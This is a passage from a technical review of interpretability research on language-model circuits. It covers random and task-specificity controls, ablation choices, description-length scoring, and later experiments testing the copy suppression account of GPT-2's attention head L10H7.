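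Larger models seem to allow some of the same freedom in which circuit explains a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their circuit searches with new samples of equally common tokens. In the largest model they studied, Pythia-1.4B, two such circuits shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, although they performed the task about equally well. By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed only the highest-ranked connections of a GPT-2 circuit and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. The best replacement had a faithfulness score of 0.02, compared with 0.86 for the original circuit. Both results could hold if a few connections are indispensable and many others are interchangeable, which would fit Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that most of their circuits shared a core.

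Agreement on a corpus also gives no direct evidence about inputs outside it. For example, an explanation that L10H7 suppresses copies in English and promotes them in Welsh would score the same as the copy suppression account on a corpus without Welsh. A sample can also miss rare text that does occur in the corpus. If a kind of text accounts for one position in a million, a sample of 100,000 independent positions has about a 90% chance of containing none of it. To extend an explanation to new inputs, researchers need either experiments on those inputs or evidence about the mechanism, such as the tests on the weights of L10H7.

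### Controls in studies of circuits

The most common control is to compare a circuit with random sets of the same size, and good circuits usually pass easily. Each of Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of connections. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, circuits in four models scored between 85.6 and 93.5 percentage points above random ones. The random score is still worth measuring because it is not always zero. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

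An explanation can beat random sets and still get important facts about the circuit wrong. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits for the sentences about names in GPT-2 Small, using thousands of combinations of settings from published work. Two of these circuits overlapped by 14% on average, about 45 times what chance would produce. Yet 47.9% of the combinations led to the claim that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers, and 43.6% to the claim that it depends mainly on late ones. Some of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but the claims still differed in 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits, compared with 38% for random sets.

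A harder control tests whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models and compared the damage from deleting a task's own circuit with the average damage from deleting the other tasks' circuits. They used two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and built circuits either from whole heads and MLPs or from single neurons within the MLPs. The table gives the extra accuracy lost when they deleted the task's own circuit, along with the circuits' consistency, which is the share of a single prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's prompts.

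| Units | Search method | Extra accuracy lost (points) | Recurring share (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

On most tasks, deleting a circuit of heads and MLPs did more damage than deleting a random set with the same mix of components. But deleting another task's circuit did almost as much damage as deleting the task's own, because the circuits shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and three heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. A researcher who ran only the random control would have mistaken generally important components for task-specific ones. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred across prompts.

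An explanation of L10H7 could score well because it fits late attention heads in general. McDougall and colleagues address this directly by comparing L10H7 with other heads. Reporting the other heads' scores alongside L10H7's 76.9% would be more informative than reporting only that L10H7 came first, because a lead of forty points would be much stronger evidence than a lead of two that the explanation is specific to L10H7.

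Testing on held-out prompts guards against explanations that fit only the prompts used to find them, but the choice of replacement for missing signals can still make the score misleading. Geng and colleagues found this in models whose mechanisms are known in advance. In one such model, the known mechanism matched the model's answers on 99.89% of held-out tests. They compared it with altered circuits of the same size and checked whether KL divergence ranked the circuit with better held-out answers higher. When they replaced missing signals with signals from other prompts, the worse circuit ranked higher in 1.1% of comparisons. When they used zeros instead, this happened in 71.7% of comparisons, and the higher-ranked circuits' agreement with the model was 61 percentage points lower on average.

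Geng and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the remaining components receiving altered inputs. They selected 100 cases where KL divergence had consistently favoured the worse circuit, and restored some of the original signals outside both circuits. KL divergence then favoured the better circuit in 96 of them. This problem should affect CSPA much less, because CSPA changes only the head's direct effect and leaves the inputs to later heads and MLPs unchanged.

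Another possible control is description length, which penalises both empty and overly elaborate explanations. This method adds the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections its errors require, and selects the explanation with the smallest total. KL divergence fits this approach well because it is also a code length, the average number of extra nats needed to encode a token drawn from the clean distribution with a code designed for the ablated one.

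In the improved attention test for L10H7, for example, the scaling factors and constants amount to about 100,000 learned numbers, which would take about 1.1 million nats to describe at 16 bits each. Suppose mean ablation causes an average divergence of 0.01 nats. Raising the score from 25% to 61% then saves 0.0036 nats per position, so the total saving would match the length of the description only after about 310 million positions, even if the learned numbers produced the whole improvement. Lower precision would shorten the description. A fair count would also include anything that a test copies from the original model, such as the attention weights that CSPA reuses.

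Researchers who search for circuits already use a simpler version of this idea when they weigh circuit size against KL divergence. Bayat Makou and colleagues first kept only the pruning thresholds for which no alternative gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the model. A threshold that pruned nothing would also pass this test, because no circuit is closer to the model than the model itself. The researchers therefore still had to choose one of the remaining thresholds for each model.

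### Later tests of the copy suppression account

The copy suppression account makes predictions beyond the 76.9% score, and later researchers have tested some of them. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how L10H7 and L11H10 affect GPT-2 when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeats the sentence without its last word. GPT-2 usually repeats the false answer. Ortu and colleagues had earlier found that strengthening the two heads' attention to the false answer made the model give the true one more often.

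Campregher and colleagues reproduced this effect. GPT-2 normally gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts, and to 5,274 when they multiplied the attention by 10. Strengthening random heads in the same layers by up to the same factor had little effect. At 100 times the normal attention, the model gave only 70 true answers as its predictions broke down.

These results could mean that the heads specifically suppress false statements, or that they suppress any answer the model is about to copy from the prompt. To test which, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answers in the prompts with true ones. If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening them should now do little harm, but the share of true answers fell steadily, to below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times. This is the result expected from copy suppression, and the experiment used prompts and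 attention strengths very different from those used to measure the 76.9%.

The heads also did not seem to recall facts. In 62.3% of the original prompts, the true answer was part of the subject, so the model could copy it. At ten times the normal attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others. Suppressing the false answer seems to leave the model with its next-best guess, which is often another word from the prompt.

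Campregher and colleagues set the attention themselves, so their experiment supports the account of what the heads write but not of when they attend. They did not rerun CSPA. They also found that the strength of the heads' effect depended heavily on the type of answer, such as a place or an organisation, although its direction stayed the same in GPT-2. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, some heads favoured the copied answer for certain types and the true answer for others. An average over all types would make such heads look unimportant.

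*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman et al., 2025) gives a different account of the heads that Ortu and colleagues identified, describing them as copy regulators that penalise copying false statements and reward copying true ones. For L10H7 and L11H10, this is hard to reconcile with the fall in true answers when the prompt already stated the truth, because rewarding true copies should have made those answers more likely. That experiment directly tests whether the heads reward true copies, and its result favours general copy suppression.

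Evidence from other models is more mixed. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced Ortu and colleagues' main results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that intervening on the heads did not work for subjects that were rare in the original dataset. Both results fit McDougall and colleagues' observation that suppressing heads are weaker in larger models.

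Dahiya and Blondin looked for suppressing heads in fully trained Pythia models by mean-ablating one head at a time on sentences with a repeated name. In each of three models, they selected the head whose removal most weakened the model's preference for the right name. All three heads attended to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average weights of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527 in the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These heads help with the task by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas L10H7 lowers the right name's. To show that they perform copy suppression in McDougall and colleagues' sense, a researcher would also need to change what the model predicts and check that the heads' attention changes accordingly.
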